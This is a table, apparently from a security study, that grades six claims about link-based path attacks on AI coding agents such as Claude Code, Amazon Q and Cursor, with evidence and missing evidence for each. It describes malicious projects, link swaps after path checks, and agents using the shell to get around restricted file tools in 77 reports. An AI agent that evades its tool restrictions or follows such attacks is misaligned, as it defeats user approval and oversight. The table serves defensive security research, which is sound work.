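| 1. Links defeat tools that check a path as text | Supported | Advisories for Claude Code, Amazon Q and the MCP file server, and approval prompts that showed the wrong file | A published attack that swaps the link after the check, or uses a hard link |
| 2. The attacker needs no account on the machine | Supported | A malicious project is enough for Amazon Q, and Cursor's agent could create the link itself. The `/copy` flaw is an exception | A known attack outside the laboratory |
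| 3. The Linux link rule won't stop the attack | Untested | The rule's own logic lets a user follow her own links | A test that reports whether the rule was on |
| 4. Dropping privileges won't help | Partly supported | The published repairs changed path checks, and some agents confine commands in a sandbox. Agents still damaged files inside the sandbox | A test of an agent that switches identity |
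| 5. The attack window lasts seconds or longer | Partly supported | 1.70 seconds between calls in chat tasks, and successful attacks on all ten web agents | A measured attack on files |
| 6. Repairing one tool leaves the others exposed | Supported | Agents used the shell to get around restricted file tools in 77 reports | A count of how often this happens in normal use |
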